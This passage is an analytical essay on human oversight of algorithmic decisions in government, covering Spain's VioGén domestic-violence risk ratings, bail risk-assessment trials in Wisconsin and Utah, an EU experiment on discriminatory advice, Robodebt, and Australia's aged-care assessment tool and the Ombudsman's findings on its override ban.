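Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the danger that a woman who reports violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer answers questions about the case. The software multiplies each answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an audit by Eticas, a Spanish foundation that examines algorithms. The total determines the woman's risk level, which influences the protection police give her. The lowest level is negligible,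 followed by low and medium.

Officers can raise the rating if they think it is too low. Eticas reports that they leave it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases and concludes that the algorithm in effect determines who gets protection. About 45 per cent of cases receive the lowest rating.

The Spanish ministry never accepted Eticas's repeated offers of a free and confidential internal audit, so Eticas reconstructed the system's behaviour from outside, with the help of the Ana Bella Foundation. Of the women it interviewed, 80 per cent reported problems with VioGén. Only 35 per cent knew their risk score, and women who do not know that the police have rated them as low risk cannot point out what the police missed.

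In a sample of 98 domestic-violence killings between 2010 and 2022, VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died in a fire at her home three weeks after that rating. Police arrested her former partner.

The rating can also influence people who did not produce it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes the case of a mother who asked a judge to bar her children's father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both children.

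The ratings may still be useful despite these deaths. Of the 92,000 active cases, VioGén classed 83 per cent as facing little risk, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). If the same proportion held during the years of the killings, women with higher ratings made up 17 per cent of cases but 44 per cent of the victims in the sample, and were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women with low ratings. More than half of the victims still came from the two lowest levels because those levels contain so many women. This comparison is rough and may understate how well the ratings identify dangerous cases, since the police protect women with higher ratings more closely and may have prevented some killings.

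Women with low ratings can still be in danger. Spanish Interior Ministry figures, also reported by The Star, show that about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. AlgorithmWatch nevertheless found that nobody believed things would be better without the system. To judge whether officers should have overridden more ratings, one would need to know what they knew about the 55 women when they accepted the low ratings.

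### Reading an override rate

If officers keep 95 per cent of ratings, they may be approving whatever appears on the screen, or the ratings may be right about 95 per cent of the time. If staff at two agencies each review 1,000 results and override 50, the first explanation could be true at one agency and the second at the other.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the software | 50 | 200 |
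| Wrong results that staff correct | 45 | 10 |
| Right results that staff change | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong results after the review | 10 | 230 |

Both agencies would report an override rate of 5 per cent, but staff at agency A are good at spotting wrong results, while staff at agency B did no better than if they had picked the 50 cases at random. Agency B's staff made the results worse, because they changed more right results than wrong ones.

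Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *c* the chance that staff change a wrong result and *m* the chance that they change a right one. For a yes-or-no decision, the override rate is

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *m*

and the review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *m*. If 5 per cent of results are wrong, staff must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one. If 20 per cent are wrong, four times is enough to break even. The better the software, the more discerning its reviewers have to be, or they will do more harm than good.

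This assumes that all errors are equally serious, which they seldom are. A police officer who raises a rating needlessly wastes some patrol time, but leaving a dangerous case at "low" can lead to a death. If 95 per cent of ratings are correct and one missed danger counts as much as ten needless increases, officers need only be about twice as likely to raise a rating that is too low as one that is correct for their increases to do more good than harm. A police force could therefore reasonably want its officers to raise far more than 5 per cent of ratings.

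An agency needs to measure how often officials override results it knows to be wrong and, separately, how often they override results it knows to be right. Researchers could estimate something close to both rates in Allegheny County because a software fault had displayed miscalculated scores to call screeners.

### Professionals with fair and unfair advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment to test whether human reviewers stop a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each had five minutes to do as many sums as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

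The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used the applicant's gender and nationality and turned out to favour men and Germans. The "fair" models left both out.

Finally, 1,411 professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Human resources staff chose whom to hire to do the sums, and bankers chose whom to lend to. The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose did better. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic model. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

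The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and neither model influenced their choices much. Even when a model rated one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), shows what they lost as a result.

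| | No model | Generic model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repaid by the applicants whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Loan repaid by the applicants whom the model recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums done by the applicants whom recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done by the applicants whom the model recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

The table probably makes the models look better than they are, because the researchers trained them on the same applicants whom the professionals later had to choose between, and had no separate group to test them on. The researchers acknowledge that the results may therefore overstate how well the models would work on new people.

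The professionals mostly ignored the advice, but it still affected whom they chose. Those who worked alone tended to prefer women and Germans. The generic model shifted choices towards men and further away from Italians. The shorter paper finds that a bias against men became a bias against women, whereas the full report finds this reversal among male professionals and a smaller bias overall. The fair model reduced the preference for women, but German professionals who used it were as biased against Italians as those who worked alone.

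The discriminatory model influenced the outcome even though staff rejected the software's advice almost as often as they accepted it. An agency that looked only at overrides would have missed this. A high override rate therefore does not prove that staff are correcting the right cases, and a low rate may have causes other than staff approving everything blindly.

Asking staff would not have helped either. The professionals' reported reliance on the model was unrelated to how often they had followed it, and those with the discriminatory model rated it about as fair as those with the fair model rated theirs.

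Other research suggests that officials may follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already think. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who studied public-sector decisions, call this selective adherence. It could be worse than simple automation bias, because an official who already distrusts a group would accept the flags on its members and question the flags on everyone else. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, similarly found that officials who deal directly with the public trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement.

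The Joint Research Centre's results only partly fit this. Gaudeul and colleagues write that professionals followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. However, their stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about as much with a model as without one.

Choosing who will be good at sums is also very different from deciding whether a family keeps its benefits. The participants had never met the applicants and had no file to consult, so they could not have found anything the model had missed.

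### Bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah

Two American trials tested risk scores in real decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature alone or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age, criminal record and current charge to estimate the risk of a new offence or a missed court date. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab gave the commissioner the assessment in only half of the hearings, chosen at random.

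The lab ran a similar trial in four counties in Utah, where judges decided from written files, without hearing from the arrested person or a lawyer. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed data on 9,855 cases from the trial.

In both places the researchers calculated the recommendation for every case, including cases where the judge did not see it. The table compares how often judges departed from the recommendation. The Dane County percentages come from the counts of 1,891 cases in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

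| | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: tool advised bail, judge released | 57% | 48% |
| Dane County: tool advised release, judge set bail | 15% | 11% |
| Utah: tool advised against simple release, judge released | 15% | 16% |
| Utah: tool advised release, judge set bail | 80% | 72% |

Judges in Dane County departed from 48 per cent of the tool's advice when they saw it, and their decisions differed from 57 per cent of it when it was hidden. Showing them the advice therefore reduced disagreement by about nine percentage points. Most of the disagreement arose because the judges were more lenient than the tool, not because they had reviewed its advice. Without the column for hidden assessments, an agency might conclude that judges were checking the advice vigorously and rejecting half of it.

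Judges in Dane County found the tool too harsh, while judges in Utah found the same tool too lenient. An agency therefore can't assume that its staff will treat a score the way staff elsewhere do.

It is harder to find out whether the judges were right to depart from the advice, because nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose that each group contains 1,000 arrested people, of whom 750 would stay out of trouble if released. The researchers do not know this number, but random assignment makes it roughly equal in both groups. If judges with the assessment release 600 people who then stay out of trouble, and judges without it release 580, the assessment has spared about 20 people an unnecessary bail demand. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing whether the number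 who would stay out of trouble is 750 or 900.

Using this method on the interim data from Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions when judges saw the tool's advice. In cases where the tool advised bail, they also found no sign that seeing the advice made judges better at knowing when to reject it. If the county had followed every recommendation, however, it would have demanded bail unnecessarily from more people. Llama 3, an open language model, made the same kind of mistake when the researchers gave it the same facts.

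The final results are similar. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the assessment changed some decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new offences, commissioners released 45 per cent on a signature when they saw the assessment and 58 per cent when they did not. But 28 per cent of people in the group with the assessment committed a new offence, compared with 27 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly between the groups either.

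Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The tool was poor at distinguishing risky people from others in Dane County, and bail hardly affected what people did. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of those arrested would misbehave if released on a signature but not if required to post bail. For the other 95 per cent, even a perfect override would have changed only whether the person had to find money for bail.

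Like Wang and colleagues, who reject deciding by prediction, Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score does not show what the intervention would change. Bail may even make some people more likely to offend. The researchers therefore propose a "triage score" that would reflect the likely result of each possible decision, but they have not yet built one.

In the Utah study, the benefit of showing judges the assessment depended on how much weight was given to the burden of bail. The more weight it was given, the better the decisions made with the assessment looked, because judges who saw it demanded bail less often. An agency therefore has to decide what it counts as a mistake before it can say whether an override was correct.

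Other evidence suggests that American judges are not especially deferential. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* explains that judges often ignore risk assessment tools, which have therefore done little to reduce bail and detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and found that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They also found little evidence about when overriding a score makes a decision better or worse. Judges are used to deciding independently and have the status to do so, which may be why they behave so differently from Polish clerks.

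### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Laws and policies on government algorithms often require a person to oversee the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that such rules can do harm. He says people are generally unable to oversee algorithms as the rules intend, so the requirement gives a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty tool it could not have defended on its merits, because an official will supposedly catch the mistakes. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

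Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show with evidence that their staff can oversee it as planned. The public would review this justification before an agency could adopt the algorithm. Under such a rule, the Polish government would have had to test whether clerks could recognise a wrong profile before it used profiles to determine what help people got.

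One reply is that imperfect oversight can still prevent harm. Judges in Dane County spared more people unnecessary bail by departing from the tool than they would have if they had been required to follow it. Australia, by contrast, banned overrides of its aged-care assessment tool. But the Dane County evidence also supports Green's argument, because the judges decided just as well without the tool, so their oversight mainly protected people from a risk the county had created by adopting it.

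Another reply is that officials do more than correct errors. *Better Together?*, a legal article on the EU's AI Act (unrelated to the Colorado trial of the same name), treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness. A claimant may want to explain her situation to somebody who can understand it and who has to answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep officials involved, but it does not justify using their presence to excuse a tool with a high error rate. An official who has four minutes for each case can also offer little empathy.

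Green's proposal would also take time. The Dane County trial began in 2017, and the researchers delivered their final report in January 2024. An agency that had to wait that long would have to keep using its old procedure in the meantime, and the old procedure may be worse. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, had biases of their own. A trial that measures new crimes needs years of follow-up, but an agency can test in a few weeks whether its staff notice wrong results.

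The AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Knowing about a bias does not necessarily help people resist it, though. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that their model could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced their choices.

### Testing and supporting the reviewers

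An agency can deliberately recreate what happened by accident in Allegheny County. It can take closed cases in which the right result is known, attach a wrong score to some and a correct score to others, and mix them into the normal workload. Staff review them without knowing which cases are tests. The agency must intercept the decisions on test cases before they affect anyone, and it should never put a false score on a live case, especially one that involves violence.

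If staff correct 60 of 100 wrong scores in such a test, the true rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent, which is precise enough to tell careful review from routine approval. The agency would need several times as many test cases to compare offices or to check whether staff correct mistakes less often for some groups of people. Whether staff leave correct scores unchanged matters as much as whether they fix wrong ones, since staff who suspect a test may start to change every score.

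The result also depends on how obvious the planted errors are. A score that puts a pensioner in the wrong age group is easier to spot than one that gives too much weight to an old debt. Errors found through real appeals would make a more realistic test than errors a manager invents.

Staff may find it easier to resist a wrong score if they form their own view first. *To trust or to think*, a 2021 study cited by *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), found that "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance on AI. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people think before they accept its advice, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

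Having officials judge each case before they see the score also produces useful data. Suppose that officials judge 70 of 100 test cases correctly on their own, but only 55 after they have seen a wrong score. Seeing the wrong scores has then led to a net loss of 15 correct decisions. The override rate would show only that officials rejected the wrong score 55 times.

People who commit to an answer first may also dismiss good advice. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment already used the models too little, if the models were as good as they seemed. An agency should therefore find out whether its staff trust the software too much or too little before it changes how they work.

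Staff also need time to check scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. Spending ten more minutes on each of 1,000 cases a month takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time post. If the agency has already counted that post among the savings from automation, it has in effect decided not to have the results checked properly.

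The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An official who gets no feedback can repeat a mistake for years and not notice. The researchers also recommend that agencies review overrides for bias, because officials can use them to favour some applicants over others.

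Such a review can easily discourage all overrides. The interviewed professionals tended to put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness, so they would probably notice if managers treated every departure from the software as a problem. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people show less automation bias when they must justify their decisions to others. But if only those who depart from a score have to give reasons, as supervisors in Allegheny County do when they reject a default investigation, agreeing with the score is the safest course.

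An agency could instead ask officials for short written reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where they accepted the score. It could also promise not to penalise an official who gave sound reasons if the case later turns out badly. If a Spanish police officer raised a woman's risk rating, for example, superiors would judge the decision by what the woman had told police that day, whether or not she was attacked again.

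## Australia's aged-care assessment tool

In Australia, staff who assess older people for home care fill in a questionnaire, and since November 2025 a fixed set of rules has turned their answers into a funding level. The law gives the staff no power to replace that level, even if they notice that it is wrong. Critics compare the arrangement to Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that also removed an official's check.

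### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's welfare department used a simple calculation to look for overpaid benefits. The correct benefit depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefit for the other 13. The software would spread the total of A$26,000 evenly, as A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. If the full benefit was A$600 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 reduced it to zero, the department would demand 13 × A$600, or A$7,800, although the claimant had been entitled to all of it. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and those who claim benefits for part of a year seldom have them.

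Officials had previously checked such discrepancies, if necessary by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt the department dropped this check and shifted the burden of proof to claimants, who had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they could not, the department calculated the debt from the average.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt had no legal basis. By then the department had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the method was unlawful unless the law changed. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had taken their own lives after the department pursued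 them for debts.

The government promised to refund what it had collected. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and a further A$475 million in September 2025.

### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home began on 1 November 2025. The national programme pays for help such as nursing and cleaning so that older people can stay in their homes. *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, published in Pearls and Irritations, explains that before the programme began, a specialist assessor gathered information about the person and used clinical judgement to approve a package of care. The new programme has eight levels, up from four under the old packages.

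Assessors now use the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured questionnaire about a person's physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. Non-clinical staff can complete home support assessments and clinical staff can complete comprehensive ones, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). Assessors can enter the answers online or in an app, or record them on paper first.

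The questionnaire combines 11 validated tools, or sets of questions that researchers have already tested, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The designers then used expert scores to estimate how much support people with different needs require. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls the result a rules-based algorithm. The algorithm does not learn from new cases, and the same answers always lead to the same level of support.

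A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. A mistake in this category can matter as much as a wrong funding level, because the right amount is no use to someone who dies before it arrives. SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* (2026) describes a man whom the system had rated as low priority before he died. His death alone cannot establish that the rating was wrong, or that a higher one would have saved him.

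The questionnaire has 622 questions. Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, cites the aged-care researcher Kathy Eagar's estimate that the algorithm uses only 20 per cent of them, or about 125. The other answers may help to plan a person's care, but they cannot change the funding level, even if an assessor records something unusual and important in them.

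Eagar gave a Senate inquiry the example of two people whose needs are identical except for a one-point difference in their daily functioning scores. One gets level 5, worth A$41,000 a year, and the other gets level 8, worth A$80,000. If the algorithm simply added up points, crossing a cut-off by one point could move a person only to the next level. A jump of three levels suggests that the rules branch, with different rules applying on each side of a cut-off. A small error in a single answer can then nearly halve a person's funding.

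The answers still depend on the assessor. Two assessors may judge differently whether a woman who can dress herself on a good day "needs help" with dressing. Weisenberger reports that one in four people are assessed by phone. An assessor on the phone cannot watch how someone gets out of a chair. The department told The Weekly SOURCE that most assessments are face-to-face, which is consistent with Weisenberger's figure, and that assessors have to make an extra effort to protect the quality of remote ones.

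The ban on overrides also tempts assessors to record false answers. An assessor who believes that a man needs level 6 and sees the software produce level 4 cannot change the level, but could go back and record his mobility as worse than it is. An override would leave a record of the disagreement and the reasons for it, whereas a false answer looks like any other, so anyone who later uses the data to improve the rules will rely on false information.

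### Who removed the override

The government removed the software's override function before the launch without consulting care providers or consumer advocates, senators learned at a hearing described in Aged Care Guide. The purpose, according to Open Forum, was consistency.

Officials knew in advance that this would be a sensitive point. On 14 October 2025, eighteen days before the launch, one of them sent a colleague an email marked as highly important, with the subject "Dot points on override". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released the email under freedom-of-information law in *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, received an explicit warning three days before the launch. If that is right, he went ahead knowing that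 assessors would have no power to override the result.

The ban was therefore a policy choice, which the law now backs. In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" and complained that experienced clinicians could not override the algorithm (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The assessor only supplies the answers, and no later step lets a person who knows the case reject the level before it takes effect. Under the European Commission's distinction between recommendations and decisions, the tool's output is therefore a decision, although Rae and the government describe the tool as supporting decisions.

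### The government's reasons

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and equitably. The point about limited money is a serious one. Suppose that 100,000 people receive an average of A$35,000 a year, and that assessors raise the funding of one person in ten by A$10,000. The increases cost A$100 million, enough to pay for about 2,900 average packages. On a fixed budget, an assessor who raises one person's funding leaves less for people still waiting, whom the assessor never sees.

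This is a reason to control overrides, but it does not require a ban. The department could set a budget for them, check why some offices use them more than others, and require a second opinion for large increases. The ban also wastes money when the tool sets a level too high, because assessors cannot lower it.

Consistency is another advantage. Under the old system, two people with the same needs could get different packages because they had different assessors. A fixed rule removes that difference once the answers are entered. But the rule is consistent only about what it measures. If two people give the same answers to the 125 questions that count, but one has a disease that will leave her unable to walk within months, giving both the same level may be unfair even though it is consistent.

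In a March 2026 radio interview, Rae said the tool was "doing a good job". According to HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026), the minister said that waits for an assessment had fallen from as much as ten months to consistently less than one. Ten months was the maximum, and the audit office puts the average wait outside hospitals at 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the launch. A fall to under a month would still be a clear improvement. But an override comes after the assessment interview, so banning overrides does little to shorten the wait for an assessment.

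Rae also attributed A$4 billion in unspent funds to past over-allocation and wanted to redirect the money to people in genuine need. Assessors may have approved more care than some people needed. But people also leave funds unspent when they cannot find a care worker or are saving for when they need more help. The total alone does not show why the money was unspent, so it is weak evidence that clinical judgement was too generous.

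### What the trials had tested

The department and its critics disagree about whether anyone tested the tool. The department cites 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in the financial year 2024–25. *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from the Nationals, an opposition party, reports that government officials told senators the current algorithm had no live trial before its launch.

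According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the 22,000 trials tested the questions, and the department used the later assessments to change the classification algorithm. A trial of the questions can show that assessors understand them and that an interview takes a reasonable time, but not whether the final rules give a person with dementia enough money. Data used to shape the rules are also a poor test of them, because the rules may work less well for people whose data were not used.

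The 200,000 assessments could have supported a better test because they come from the period before November 2025, when assessors still used their own judgement to approve a package. Running the finished rules on those records would show how often the algorithm and the assessor disagreed, in which direction and for what kinds of people. Amsterdam tested its welfare model on past applications in a similar way. In Australia the comparison would be imperfect because the old system had four levels and the new one has eight, but it would still reveal any group that the rules placed far lower than assessors had.

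Some of the confusion arises because sources give different start dates. News reports usually date the tool from November 2025, when its results became binding, although assessors had already been using the questionnaire for a year or more. The audit office dates the wider single assessment system from December 2025, whereas the department dates that system's workforce from December 2024. A claim that the tool was used for years before its launch may therefore be true of the questionnaire but not of the rules that now set people's funding.

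### The Ombudsman's report

By April 2026 assessors, families and advocacy organisations had made hundreds of complaints, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The Australian Human Rights Commission said in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* that human oversight, transparency and review were essential to protect older people. But MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into the complaints might never examine the algorithm itself.

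The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published the report *Automation and Oversight in Aged Care* on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, partly because assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. In a passage that Weisenberger quotes, Anderson considers it unsatisfactory that nobody can fall back on human judgement when a case calls for it.

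Anderson also rejected the claim that the system's consistency justified public trust. The Ombudsman thought that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A reasonable person, in the Ombudsman's view, would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", because public information did not adequately explain how the answers produced a result.

People often use that phrase for machine-learning models whose workings even their builders cannot fully explain. The aged-care algorithm is a list of rules that its designers wrote, so the department could publish all of them. On 6 October, three weeks before the report, it published information about how the algorithm assigns funding levels. Anderson welcomed this but could not yet tell whether it would let independent experts work out people's results. That test is demanding and useful, because an expert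 or family adviser who can work out a woman's funding level from her answers can also find out which answer kept her from the next level.

The Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations. The first was to provide a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, plain-language explanations, and public access to the business rules and algorithms. The second was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. A single department could have carried out all of the first recommendation, but an auditor for automated decisions across government needs a cabinet decision. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the federal government is preparing rules, with the Attorney-General leading the work.

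The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel on aged care, drew it because clinical assessors cannot override the algorithm even when they disagree with it. In both cases, the government also left the people affected to discover and contest mistakes. But Robodebt's calculation was wrong in principle and had no basis in law. The aged-care tool has a legal basis, and its algorithm, which estimates people's needs from 11 established questionnaires, might be right most of the time.

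Nobody knows how often the tool's results are wrong. The Ombudsman did not test whether they were clinically correct or establish how many people had received a wrong one, so the charity's concern was justified. The finding of unreasonable administration does not depend on the error rate. Even if only one result in a hundred were wrong, an agency that does about 200,000 assessments a year would get about 2,000 people's care wrong, and its staff would have no power to correct the errors they recognised.

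It is also unclear who is responsible for such a mistake. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, told Weisenberger's news outlet that the tool is outside its remit because it determines funding, not clinical outcomes. Astha Tomar, president of the psychiatrists' college, warned against making clinicians responsible for "systems over which they have limited control". Days after the Ombudsman's report, health officials at a Senate hearing could not answer basic questions about how the tool works. Weisenberger adds that the government is introducing a similar assessment for people with disabilities, and that assessors cannot change its results either.

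### What the review figures can show

Older people who disagree with a decision can ask for a review. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers ruled on the substance of 224 decisions and changed 132 of them, which is 59 per cent of those 224 and 24 per cent of all 541. Weisenberger reports that 13 per cent of completed reviews led to a different result, but no combination of these four counts produces so low a share. The 13 per cent figure probably covers another period or uses a different definition of a change, for example one that leaves out decisions that a reviewer set aside without raising the person's funding.

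The withdrawn requests make the 59 per cent uncertain. Some people may have withdrawn because the department arranged a new assessment, and others because they were too ill or tired to continue. The share of decisions changed would have been 30 per cent if reviewers had affirmed all 215 decisions in the withdrawn requests, and 79 per cent if they had changed them all.

A larger problem is that people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone who gets too little help has more reason to appeal than someone with enough, and someone with a persistent daughter is more likely to do it than someone who lives alone. Let *e* be the share of all results that are wrong, *a* the chance that a wrong result reaches a ruling, and *r* the same chance for a right one. If reviewers always recognise a wrong result, then

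132 / 92 = *e* / (1 − *e*) × *a* / *r*

The left side is about 1.43. The right side contains two unknowns, the share of wrong results and how much more likely wrong results are to reach a ruling, so quite different error rates fit the same figures.

| Wrong results are likelier to reach a ruling by a factor of | Share of all results that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 100 | 1.4% |

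The claim that the algorithm is wrong in 59 per cent of cases relies on the assumption in the first row, which is hardly credible. The small number of appeals does not show that the algorithm is usually right either, because people may fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the quality of the result. Weisenberger counts 834 formal challenges since the programme began, which is roughly one for every 200 assessments if assessments continued at about 200,000 a year. Those who did not challenge their result include both satisfied people and people who did not know they could object.

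The growth in challenges is also hard to interpret. Weisenberger reports challenges at nearly five times the previous year's rate, and The Nationals report nearly six times. The two figures may cover different months. Adding either to other organisations' complaint counts could count the same family more than once, since a family can complain to several bodies and also request a review. A new programme with new funding levels would probably have produced more disputes even with a good algorithm, but an increase this large is still a reason to look further, particularly as it followed the removal of the assessor's discretion.

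Appeals are more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes the system makes. If many of the 132 successful cases involved the same disease or question, the department could look for everyone else with that disease or answer and correct their results without waiting for them to appeal. It should also record why a reviewer changed a decision, to distinguish assessors' errors, which call for training, from faults in the rules, which produce an unreasonable level even when every answer is correct.

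The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Single Assessment System (SAS) quarterly needs assessment data report* (2026) covers the number of assessments and how long they take. An agency can improve on both measures while giving more people the wrong level of support.

### Override, escalation and appeal

Anderson recommended a law that would let assessment delegates, the officials who make the formal decision, replace the tool's result with their own if the tool's is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The second ground is wider because it would cover someone whose needs the tool has measured correctly but whose circumstances make the result harsh. This ground is close to the Dutch idea of the human measure.

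The department only "noted" this proposal. It referred to a process for escalating complex cases, which is narrower than an override. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. Three ways of correcting a result are now under discussion. With an override, the official handling the case corrects the result, and the correction takes effect at once. With an escalation, that official passes the case to someone else. With an appeal, the older person or their family challenges the result after receiving it.

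Some invented figures illustrate the differences. Suppose 1,000 assessments produce 50 wrong results, and assessors recognise and object to 25 of them. They also mistakenly object to 19 of the 950 right results (2 per cent). With an override, all 44 objections succeed. With an open escalation route, a second clinician reviews all 44 and accepts 22 of the 25 good objections and 3 of the 19 bad ones. With a restricted route, the second clinician sees only the one objection in five that counts as exceptional. For appeals, the example uses the rate of about one in 200 and generously assumes that all five people who appeal have a wrong result and win.

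| | Wrong results corrected | Right results spoiled | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal only | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Override | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| Open escalation | 22 | 3 | 31 |
| Restricted escalation | 4 | 1 | 47 |

The override corrects the most wrong results, but it leaves only slightly fewer than appeals do because assessors also change so many right results to wrong ones. If they objected to only half a per cent of the right results, the override would leave about 30 wrong results, the same as the open escalation. The experience of Polish clerks and American judges shows that an agency cannot assume its staff will use an override often enough or in the right cases, and Australia has given up the chance to find out how its assessors would use one.

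Some mistakes also matter more than others. If most of the 19 spoiled results are increases, the harm falls on the budget and on other people in the queue. If the 25 corrected results include people who could not get out of bed without help, the trade may still be worthwhile. In effect, the government, concerned about money, and the critics, concerned about neglect, weigh these two groups of results differently.

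Open escalation does best in the example, but it takes time. A person with motor neurone disease can lose the ability to walk or swallow while a second clinician works through a backlog. The department could reduce that risk by paying for care at the level the assessor proposes until the second clinician decides. It would overspend a little when an objection failed, but nobody would go without help while waiting for the decision.

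The restricted route achieves hardly anything here because it blocks most of the good objections along with the bad. The effect of the real route will depend on what counts as exceptional. A narrow definition suits rare diseases that the questionnaire does not cover. It works less well for ordinary cases where the assessor can see that the level is too low, because a common fault in the rules is not exceptional.

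Appeals are still necessary under any of these arrangements, because an assessor may have made the mistake. But if appeals are the only safeguard, they favour people with the energy and help to pursue one, and some of the people who most need care have neither. A reviewer also cannot fix a fault in the algorithm's rules if they must enter the corrected answers into the same algorithm.

### Parliament and the reviews of 2027

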